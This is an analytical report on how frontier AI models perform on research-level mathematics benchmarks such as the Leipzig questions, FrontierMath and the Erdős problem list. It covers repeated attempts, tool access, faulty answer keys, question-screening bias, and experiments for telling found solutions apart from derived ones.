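Forty-nine mathematicians wrote the Leipzig questions between April 1 and May 15, 2026, and submitted most of them during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. They were not paid. The guidelines called for answers that a reader could not guess and ruled out questions that were hard only because of the computation. Solutions had to use only public results, a rule meant to keep models from failing merely because they had not learned the source material.

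Stump and colleagues tested models on the questions in four stages.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Best model's average per attempt | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 52 | 16 |
| 3 | June 2 | 2 | 3 | 88 | 79 | 2 |
| 4 | September 28 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 91 | 1 |

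The best model was GPT-5.5 in the first two stages and GPT-5.5 Pro in the third. In Stage 1, GPT-5.5 was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (15), Claude Opus 4.7 (13), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (10) and Grok 4.3 (6). Stage 4 used seven newer models, two of which also ran in a slower "Pro" mode:

| Stage 4 configuration | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 |
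| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 |

The test conditions changed between stages, so the rise from 44 to 91 does not measure how much the models improved. Models had no web search or code execution in Stage 1, and nearly all had both in Stage 4. The 75 in Stage 2 counts every question that GPT-5.5 got right at least once in 20 tries. In Stage 3, the team reran GPT-5.5 Pro whenever it returned nothing but did not do the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, which left 14 to 19 questions unanswered in each of its three runs.

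The questions had also been online without answers since June, before any of the Stage 4 models came out. Many of the questions draw on recent papers by their contributors, and those papers are now reaching the public literature. Stump and colleagues think this may already have raised the September scores.

The count of unsolved questions covers all attempts so far, so it can only fall as more are made. In Stage 4 alone, all nine configurations failed on the same four questions.

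### Question 034

Leipzig question 034 shows how much can depend on knowing which theorem to quote. It starts with an elliptic curve E, a curve whose points can be added together. The coordinates of these points lie in ℂₚ, a number system where p is a prime and a number is small if it is divisible by a high power of p.

The question includes two assumptions about E. The first is that E is "without complex multiplication", which means that its only endomorphisms (maps from E to itself that respect addition) are multiplications by whole numbers. These endomorphisms form a group of rank 1, where the rank is the number of independent elements needed to generate the group, ignoring elements of finite order. The second is that E has "good supersingular reduction". Roughly, this means that reducing the equation of E modulo p gives another elliptic curve, Ē, whose endomorphisms form a group of rank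 4, the highest rank possible for an elliptic curve.

E × E is the surface whose points are pairs of points of E. X is an infinite cover of this surface, and each point of X is an endless sequence of points of E × E in which multiplying each entry by p gives the previous one. The problem is to find the rank of the Néron–Severi group of X, allowing division by p. This group classifies line bundles, which attach a line to every point of a space, and treats two bundles as the same if one deforms continuously into the other.

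Two published results give the answer:

1. For a product of two elliptic curves, the Néron–Severi group consists of two copies of the integers and the group of maps from one curve to the other, as *Transcendental Brauer groups of cubic generalised Kummer surfaces* (2025) explains. For E × E the rank is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
2. Heuer (2021), in *Line bundles on perfectoid covers*, proved that the line bundles on a cover like X are those of the reduced surface, here Ē × Ē, once division by p is allowed.
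3. Applying the first result to Ē × Ē gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

*Zariski K3 surfaces* (2017) confirms the last step, since it gives a rank of 6 for every surface of this supersingular type. A solver who knew the product formula but not Heuer's theorem might well answer 3.

Heuer works through almost the same example, over a field of characteristic p, but the printed line gives the cover rank 3 and the original surface rank 6. The surrounding argument shows that these two ranks are swapped. A model that found this passage and copied the number would get the question wrong.

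At least one of the five current models solved Question 034 in Stage 1, in a single attempt without web search. It may have known Heuer's theorem, found another argument, or guessed. The endomorphism ring of an elliptic curve has rank 1, 2 or 4, so a solver who saw that the answer had the form 1 + 1 + r, where r is this rank, had only to choose between 3, 4 and 6. Stump and colleagues acknowledge that several questions were fairly easy to guess.

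### One attempt or twenty

If a model solves a question with probability p in each run, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per run | 3 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

In Stage 2, the order of the models changed when one correct answer in 20 attempts was enough to count a question as solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in 20% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 15%, but Claude solved 44 questions at least once and Gemini solved 40. Claude answered 19 of its 44 correctly in at most three of the 20 attempts.

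The formula applies to each question separately. If GPT-5.5 had a 52% chance on every question, it would almost certainly have solved all 100 within 20 attempts at each. It solved 27 questions on every attempt, 48 on some attempts, and 25 on none.

In May, weaker models given 20 attempts solved two of the four questions that every configuration failed in September. The newer models are not necessarily worse at these questions. If each of the nine September configurations had a 10% chance of solving a question, all nine would miss it 39% of the time.

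A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a weak model outperforms a strong one on a question, the official answer is often plausible but wrong. At the end of the Leipzig audit, authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved by Stage 3, which did not include these two.

Small differences between single runs also mean little. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 questions, including four that the other missed. GPT-6 Astra scored three points lower in Pro mode than in its ordinary mode, a difference that chance could easily explain.

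### Tools, budgets and missing answers

The Leipzig team ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice with web search. It solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. The second run also used a higher effort setting, so the interpreter may not account for the whole increase.

In the first run, the model often spent its token budget on repeated searches and gave no answer to 16 questions. The gain of 22 is larger than that, so the model had answered at least six of the newly solved questions incorrectly the first time.

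In earlier trials with the spring models, code execution had lowered scores because the models ran brute-force calculations until they timed out, so the team switched it off for Stage 1. The team also ran Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek below their highest effort settings to avoid timeouts, but ran GPT-5.5 at its highest. Part of GPT-5.5's lead in Stage 1 may come from this difference.

Question 093 is a true reformulation problem for which tools probably mattered. It tells a story about a farmer who counts antlers, birds and cats and writes seven numbers in a diary. If the counts are a, b and c, the story amounts to the equation

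a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) = 4

This equation is well known from an internet puzzle about fruit. Each number in its smallest positive whole-number solution has about 80 digits. No model solved the question until Stage 3, when GPT-5.5 Pro had web search and code execution. An earlier model could have recognised the equation and still failed, because calculating the solution by hand is hopeless. The recorded failures do not show whether any did.

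In many recorded failures, the model gave no answer. GPT-5.5 failed in 957 of its 2,000 Stage 2 runs, and it gave no answer in 611 of those failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no answer in 1,168 of its 1,594 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, gave a wrong answer in 1,012 of its 1,706 failed runs. In September, Gemini 3.8 Flash left 41 questions blank and got 41 of the other 59 right.

Time limits, token limits and software errors probably caused most of the blanks. But raising the limits would not necessarily have turned the blanks into correct answers, since a model with no workable approach also tends to run out of tokens.

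Similar problems affected FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult problems that Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contained 50 problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Grok 4 answered one of those 48 problems correctly (2%) in July 2025, and that software errors interrupted eight others. Epoch usually marked interrupted problems as wrong.

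Raising the token budget made less difference than the code interpreter had in Leipzig. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on the easier tiers with the usual budget and 29% with ten times as much. Of the systems compared, only ChatGPT Agent had web search, and it solved 14 problems that no other system solved. Epoch AI thought search was the likely reason, because some FrontierMath problems require a solver to adapt fairly obscure knowledge.

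### Questions kept because models failed them

Leipzig accepted a question only if at most three of the five current models answered it correctly. Contributors saw the models' replies, and many kept revising their questions even after meeting this threshold. Scores on the final set are therefore lower than they would be on research-level exercises in general.

As with Soohak, screening can also make the panel models look worse than they are, because some questions are included only after a model gets them wrong by bad luck. Leipzig counted those wrong answers in its Stage 1 scores.

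The later runs fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 44 in the run used for screening but averaged 52 over its 20 runs in Stage 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 15 to 20 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13 to 15. GPT-5.5's success rates on individual questions in Stage 2 suggest that chance would move its score in a single run by only about three points, so the eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the outside company that ran Stage 2 may have used different settings, which could also have raised the scores.

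It is unclear how well this kind of selection carries over to other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered four-option questions from a judicial exam until one model, shown only the options, chose correctly 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the same questions right from the options alone. The filtering had left many clues that GPT-5.6 could use but the first model could not. Similarly, a mathematics problem that the screening models fail to solve may be routine for a model outside the panel.

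Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with errors in the answer key. Suppose 10 of 100 draft questions have a wrong official answer, and 40% of the other 90 are hard enough to be kept. The final set then includes 36 sound questions and almost all 10 faulty ones, because even a correct solution to a faulty question counts as a failure. About 22% of the accepted questions are faulty, more than double the original 10%.

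For this reason, *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark outside mathematics, treats any question that every screening model misses as possibly hard, ambiguous or invalid, and has a person review it. All four models missed the same 147 of its 2,200 candidate questions.

### Wrong answer keys

The Leipzig audit found several mistakes of this kind. A language model reviewed the questions after the workshop and flagged 16 possible mathematical flaws. The authors then revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three others. During Stages 2 and 3 the authors corrected four more official answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had already given. The scores in the tables above reflect these corrections. Without them, GPT-5.5 Pro would have lost credit for three correct answers.

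Some doubtful cases may remain. Question 094 asks for the greatest number of vertices in a hyperplane section of an octahedron. For a regular octahedron the answer is 6, since a plane halfway between two opposite faces cuts out a hexagon and no plane section has more vertices. But the five current models in Stage 1 and the three in Stage 2 received no credit in 65 attempts, and it is unlikely that they all missed such a simple fact. The official answer may be 8, which is correct if "octahedron" means any polyhedron with eight faces. The published collection leaves out the official answers, so this is only a guess.

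FrontierMath had far more errors. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported on June 12 that errors affected 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Few people had expected so many errors. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had them, and in October 2025 it used 10% as a cautious figure. Until the review, a model could lose points on a large part of the benchmark for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Epoch had already found some of these cases before the review. In January 2026 it discovered that its grading software had rejected correct answers from five model configurations to one Tier 4 problem. Another problem, which was public, had been printed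 with a mistake. Several models correctly answered the printed version, but the answer key was for the intended version.

GPT-5.5's Tier 4 scores give an idea of how much the corrections mattered. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 35.4% on the old version, or 17 of 48 private problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported about 75% on the new version, or about 31 of 41.

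Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the corrections and solved them all afterwards, and none of its 17 earlier successes had been among the removed problems, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. The corrections could therefore account for most of the increase, but not quite all. OpenAI ran the first test, and Epoch ran the second at maximum reasoning effort, so different settings probably explain some of the rest.

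Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, so the errors seem to have affected models in much the same way. A faulty answer key can make models in general look much weaker at research mathematics without changing which one looks strongest.

### Why some questions take many attempts

Test conditions explain much of the change in these scores, but models also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 Leipzig questions without a code interpreter, compared with GPT-5.5's average of 52 in May. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had web search and the questions were already public, so the 16-question gap may overstate the improvement.

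Test conditions explain less about why a model solves some questions and fails others in the same test. In Stage 3, GPT-5.5 Pro had web search and code execution for all 100 questions and always returned an answer. It got 69 right in all three runs, 19 in one or two, and 12 in none. Missing tools, blank answers or a single unlucky run cannot explain why it consistently solved some questions and failed others. Wrong answer keys could explain a few of the 12, but other models solved most of those questions at some stage.

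FrontierMath shows a similar limit. In October 2025, Epoch ran GPT-5 on the easier tiers 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 39% after four and 46% after 32, with smaller gains from each doubling. Epoch then picked ten of the problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but it solved none of them. Given the errors Epoch later found, some of the ten may have had wrong answer keys. If the keys were right, GPT-5's chance of solving these problems in any one run was zero or very small.

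A small chance of success can have different causes. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model completes all ten in about one run in a thousand, and needs 709 runs for an even chance of solving the problem once. A problem that needs a single unlikely idea, such as the box experiment in Problem 3 of First Proof's June batch, could have the same success rate. Repeated runs can measure that rate, but counting correct answers doesn't reveal whether the model keeps missing one connection or keeps making mistakes in a long argument.

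## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

An experimenter can tell whether a model missed the connection to a known result or made a mistake in the proof by giving it the same problem in several fresh sessions, with more help each time, and noting which help makes it succeed.

The polygon problem shows how this works, although it is much too easy for current models. There are 16,796 ways to cut a 12-sided polygon into triangles, which is also the number of balanced strings of ten bracket pairs.

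| Help added | In the polygon example | What it suggests if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | The model can look up anything | It could not recall the result but could find it |
| The relevant paper among distractors | A paper on brackets, mixed in with 19 others | It had not found the result |
| The theorem itself | The formula for balanced strings | It had not picked out the theorem that applies |
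| The translation | The rule that matches triangles with bracket pairs | It had not seen how the theorem applies |
| An outline of the proof | The main steps in order | It could not work out the argument |

If poor coverage causes the failures, scores should rise sharply when the model gets web search or the paper. If missed connections cause them, scores should stay low until the model gets the theorem or the translation. If execution errors cause them, scores should stay low until the model gets the outline. If the test conditions cause them, mathematical help should change little, but a longer time limit or a corrected answer key should raise scores.

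No published study appears to have taken models through all these steps on the same research problems. Existing experiments each cover one or two steps, and several use textbook or competition problems.

### How one score can fit several causes

A simple model of success on a reformulation problem is

P(solve) = P(have the result) × P(connect) × P(execute) + P(solve by another route)

A model has the result if it recalls or finds it. P(connect) is the chance that a model with the result identifies how it applies, and P(execute) is the chance that it then writes a correct proof. The last term counts only runs in which the route through the published result fails, so no run counts twice.

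The four models in the next table are invented. In each of the first three, one factor is 25% and the other two are 80%, so the main route works 16% of the time. Another route succeeds in 5% of the remaining runs, which brings the score to 20%. The fourth model could solve 81% of the problems, but a time limit eliminates three quarters of its answers. We assume the outline raises P(execute) to 95%.

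| Invented model's weakness | No help | Paper | Theorem and translation | Outline as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the result | 20% | 66% | 81% | 95% |
| Misses the connection | 20% | 24% | 81% | 95% |
| Cannot execute the proof | 20% | 24% | 29% | 95% |
| Runs out of time | 20% | 22% | 24% | 24% |

All four models score 20% without help. The model that cannot execute and the one that runs out of time still look similar after both receive the theorem and its translation. An outline might also save a model enough work to finish within the time limit, so experimenters should vary the limit separately. Real help doesn't separate the factors as cleanly as in this example, where each kind fixes exactly one.

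### Closed-book against open-book

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for research mathematics. It tested seven models on 40 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. The models worked without search, with access to literature published before January 6, 2026, or with access to the live web. They had three hours per problem and had to write the proof in Lean. Each model attempted each problem twice in each condition, once stopping on its own and once with prompts to keep going.

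| Condition | Solved, out of 560 attempts | Best result on the 40 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 28 | 7 |
| Earlier literature only | 25 | 5 |
| Live web | 181 | 27 |

In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with live web access, the model had fetched a published solution. For example, Erdős Problem 152 was not solved in any of 28 attempts without live web access, but was solved in 11 of 14 attempts with it, each time after the model opened a page that led to a public Lean proof.

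The earlier literature gave no overall gain, but this is weak evidence about reformulation problems. Yao and colleagues excluded restatements of old theorems, so the earlier papers could supply only ingredients for a proof. The evidence is also weak because three of the 40 problems accounted for 44 of the 53 successes without the live web.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports a similar result for open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 did not improve the models' scores on a random sample of 100 conjectures. There may have been little to find, since for 47% of the full collection of 492 conjectures, the sequence's encyclopedia entry lists no links or references. The models had probably also trained on many of the papers. Adamczewski did not give the papers to the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6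 Sol.

Other tests don't isolate the effect of access to literature. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the Leipzig questions when it had a code interpreter, but it had web search both times. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a model tries a conjecture first with web search and then without it, but the second attempt starts from the notes of the first.

One case suggests that finding the right paper can help a model solve a hard problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

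### Supplying the paper, the lemmas or the proof

In their test of gaps in published proofs, Lyu and colleagues also gave models the paper that the original proof cites, which they could obtain for only 71 of the 200 gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 7.0% of all 200 gaps when it had to search and on 12.7% of those 71 when it was given the paper. Across all seven models, the rate was 3.2% with search and 5.1% with the paper. The comparison is rough because the two sets of gaps differ, but finding the paper was not the only obstacle.

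Even a correct description of the missing result rarely led to a usable theorem. Kimi K2 Thinking correctly described what the result had to do for 43.5% of the gaps, but it produced a usable theorem for only 3.5%.

Feldman and Karbasi (*Gödel Test*, September 2025) gave GPT-5 five new conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, with one or two source papers for each. It produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems, and one of these solutions refuted the conjecture that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. It failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. The missed-connection explanation predicts this failure, since the model had both papers, but this is only one problem and its proof may have been harder.

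*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested small models that specialise in formal proof on 613 theorems from research-level Lean projects. It independently varied whether models received the minor lemmas that the projects' human authors had proved along the way and whether they received a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The table shows how many theorems the best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved within 128 attempts.

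| | Without the written proof | With the written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Without the minor lemmas | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| With the minor lemmas | 14.7% | 16.7% |

The lemmas helped more than the proof, but even with both, the model failed on five out of six theorems. This model's main difficulty was turning a known argument into a complete Lean proof. However, some of the written proofs were too terse to follow without the rest of the project, and a current frontier model might use them much better.

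*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between recognising a theorem and proving something with it. On undergraduate and graduate textbook problems, GPT-5.4 picked the most useful theorem or idea from a list 82.9% of the time. It correctly answered 64.2% of the problems that the team had rewritten to require only a final answer, but proved 10.6% of the formal statements in Lean.

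Much of that last drop comes from the difficulty of working in Lean. Codex, an agent that uses GPT-5.4 and can run Lean and search its library, solved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 alone had failed. Most of its successful proofs were short and direct, so the model could probably find the main idea but needed help expressing it in Lean.

### Restating the same problem

*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation step by rewriting competition problems as stories. A harder version of each story hid some conditions in small puzzles. For example, a story might give the number of possible pairs of indicator lights, 300, instead of the number of lights, 25.

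Giving a model the original problem amounts to giving it a perfect translation of the story. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, a US high-school competition, GPT-5 solved 90.0% of the originals, 80.0% of the stories and 66.7% of the harder stories. The originals are public, so the model may have seen some in training, which would exaggerate the gap.

The team then looked at stories that DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B got wrong after solving the original. GPT-5 classified the errors and attributed about 80% of them to setting up the wrong mathematical problem. In one case, DeepSeek R1 did not work out that a gear limited to six rotations per minute needs at least 10 seconds for each rotation.

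Cao and colleagues also asked models to write down only the mathematical problem behind each story. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of the problems correctly, which roughly measures P(connect) in the formula above. When its formulation was correct, it gave the right answer 82.7% of the time, which roughly measures P(execute). It therefore got both the formulation and the answer right in about 67% of attempts. In about another 11%, it reached the right answer despite formulating the problem wrongly.

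GPT-5 wrote its formulations and solutions in separate runs, so it may have misread a story in one and understood it in the other. This could explain those extra successes without another route, and it means that 82.7% may underestimate the model's ability to execute. On the AIME 2025 stories, GPT-5 solved 79.2% of the problems it had formulated correctly, but 90.0% when given the original text. Supplying the correct formulation is therefore a cleaner test of execution than relying on the model to produce one.

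Having a model translate the stories into mathematics itself did not help. Qwen3-14B averaged 57.7% when it solved the stories directly and 56.2% when it first wrote out the mathematical problem and then solved that. In the second setup, the solver saw only the rewritten problem, so it could not correct a misreading. After the model was trained on pairs of stories and original problems, its formulations became much worse and the score fell to 24.6%.

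Translating a story is also easier in one respect than translating between research fields, because the story contains everything the solver needs. Yuan and colleagues had experts restate 30 of their textbook problems, which comes a little closer to a reformulation problem. In one original, the solver must prove that all the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle, and in the restatement, the solver must find the smallest convex set that contains the points.

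Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover, proved the original but not its restatement in six cases, and never the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 did so in four cases, and also never the reverse. GPT-5.4 proved only the original in two cases and only the restatement in one, a difference too small to mean anything.

Mazdarani and Toxtli's disguised versions of named theorems are a larger test of recognition. GPT-5.4 Pro's wrong answers were rarely close. Of its 377 failures, 171 named no theorem, another 171 named one from the wrong area of mathematics, and only 35 named a different theorem from the right area. All the theorems were well known, so this test cannot show how models handle a lemma from an obscure paper.

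### Seven steps and eleven attempts

Comparing a model's attempts with each step of a known solution can also show where the model fails. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, contributed a problem in arithmetic geometry to FrontierMath's Tier 4. According to NDTV's *Deeply Impressed*, GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts.

*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* divides the official solution into seven steps and checks how far each attempt got. The model being tested could run code, and its attempts shared no memory. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and left out the details that would give the solution away.

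| Step in the official solution | Full | Partial | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure inside the problem | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive related objects explicitly | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Write the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases satisfy the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
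| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final sum | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Naskręcki calls this a "last-mile problem", in which the model finds most of the pieces but cannot assemble them. The step counts suggest that most attempts went wrong earlier. Much of the later work depends on the special class in step 3, which only the successful attempt fully established. Three of the failed attempts each ended with an estimate extrapolated from small cases that was between 6.4% and 6.8% too high.

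Step 3 resembles a missed connection, since the model had to recognise familiar objects in an unfamiliar form. But the analysis doesn't show that the problem restates a published result, or that the model would have succeeded if someone had told it about the special class. A model can also solve a problem without following the official steps. Rerunning the ten failed attempts with step 3 supplied would better test whether that step was the obstacle.

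### What a hint gives away

A hint usually reveals more than the fact it states. A model given a single theorem can infer that the theorem is relevant. In Problem 3 of First Proof's June batch, for example, naming the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture would also suggest turning the random bits into sets of numbers. Listing the theorem among plausible alternatives reduces this effect, because the model still has to identify the relevant one.

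Hints can also make a model perform worse. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the theorems that came up most often in a training set, whether or not they suited the problem. Weaker models such as o3-mini tended to become less accurate. On one problem, o3-mini abandoned a sound approach when given an irrelevant theorem about means. In MathAdv, hints naming the right theorem or strategy helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially lowered the scores of two specialised provers. A failure after a hint therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability to finish.

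A fair comparison gives the unhelped model as many attempts as the helped one, because some apparent benefits of help come from the extra attempt. When Mazdarani and Toxtli gave Qwen3 Coder 480B a second try with a hint about the area of mathematics, its score rose from 46.9% to 77.5%, but a second try without a hint raised it to 74.9%. About a quarter of its original answers were in an invalid format, so some of the gain may be unrelated to recognising theorems. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) reports accuracies of 80.0% to 86.4% on mixed reasoning tasks after choosing the best rewording of each problem in hindsight, which also favours runs that succeeded by luck.

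A model that solves a problem only after seeing the relevant theorem may never have learned the theorem, may have learned it but been unable to recall it (recall is harder than recognition), or may have recalled it without seeing that it applied. Naming the theorem in a separate session and asking the model to state it helps to distinguish these cases. If the model states it accurately, poor coverage in the training data is an unlikely cause of the original failure.

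An outline can reveal anything from a goal to the whole proof. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) grades hints from level 0, which states only the next mathematical goal, to level 4, which fully derives the step where the model is stuck. The scale is meant for training models but would also suit diagnosis. A model that succeeds with a level 0 hint probably already had the skill to carry out the step, whereas one that needs level 4 may only be copying the derivation.

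A mathematician needs to check the translations, especially any written by a language model, because models often changed the scope of a statement when Wang and colleagues asked them to rewrite it. If a translation is false in the case that matters, the experimenter will have caused the recorded failure.

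## When a model succeeds: was the result found or derived?

A model's success is as hard to interpret as its failure. The model may have recalled a correct proof from training, looked it up, adapted a published argument or worked out a new one, and the proof often looks much the same in all four cases.

Blocking web access stops a model from looking up a proof but not from recalling it. A log of the model's searches and reasoning shows which pages it opened, but not what it learned in training. A proof that differs from every published one is probably not a copy, but someone has to search the literature to confirm that it differs, and experts often miss published proofs.

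### Solved problems on a list of open ones

Mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, "open" on this site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT cited a solution published about 20 years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more "open" problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

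Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that solved them. Weil's post is no longer online.

The announcement was wrong, but the finds are direct evidence that models can connect a question to obscure literature. Researchers seldom cite solutions to minor Erdős problems, and some of the papers do not mention Erdős, so searching for his name would not find them. The finds do not show how often models miss such papers, because a solution may have been in print even when a model found nothing.

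By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches. In many other cases, models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. Scientific American counted at least two original proofs that a model had produced with little human help.

### Thirteen answers from 700 problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) sorted a large set of answers by where they came from. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, Google's mathematics agent, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 correct as written. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had in mind. The other 50 relied on a reading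 he did not intend, which often made the problem trivial.

| What Aletheia did | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Solved the problem, with no earlier solution known | 652, 1051 |
| Solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution known | 654, 1040 |
| Solved the problem, but people then found an earlier solution | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Identified a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

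Nine of the 13 problems therefore already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia identified the earlier solution for only five of them and solved the other four without identifying the earlier solutions. The team checked its reasoning logs for these four to make sure it had not taken the proofs directly from the earlier sources. They could not rule out that it had learned the proofs in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

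An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. Aletheia was the first to find a simple counterexample to Problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad questions circulate widely with their solutions, so the systems may have been recalling this one.

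The first solution to a problem can also rely mostly on known results. Problem 652 concerns n points in the plane and the number of different distances from each point to the others. Erdős asked whether, when these numbers are listed from smallest to largest, the kth must exceed larger and larger multiples of √n as k grows. Aletheia was apparently the first to answer this, but its solution immediately reduces the question to published results, so Problem 652 was a reformulation problem.

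The solution to Problem 1051 is more likely to have been derived. Aletheia's proof uses a classical idea but does not seem to follow any particular human argument. The team did not think any of the four new solutions merited a paper by itself, but they later generalised this result, with help from Aletheia and another Google model, and turned it into a research paper.

The hardest part for the experts was finding out whether a solution already existed. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts found more earlier work, so they treat four as an upper limit. The figure of 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate either. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had checked whether all 700 problems were open.

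In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument for Problem 728, and Aristotle turned it into a proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution found. Kevin Barreto, who announced the proof and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that this solution and three others he was involved with closely follow earlier human arguments. The solution to Problem 728 appears to draw on work by Carl Pomerance, so the method was already in print even though a solution apparently was not.

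### Nine proofs in Lean

A citation is less likely to conceal a gap in a proof written in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 353 statements from Bloom's list that people had already translated into Lean. The agent, which relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved nine (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The nine statements come from seven numbered problems, because two of the problems have two parts. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problems, and Erdős did not pose one of those variants. Both parts of Problem 12 had been open for 56 years.

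Problem 125 had been open since 1996. Let A be the set of sums of distinct powers of 3, and B the set of sums of distinct powers of 4, with 0 in both. The question is whether the numbers a + b, with a from A and b from B, have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the whole numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level once N is large. A has roughly N^0.63 members up to N and B has roughly N^0.5, so there are more than N pairs, enough to make this plausible.

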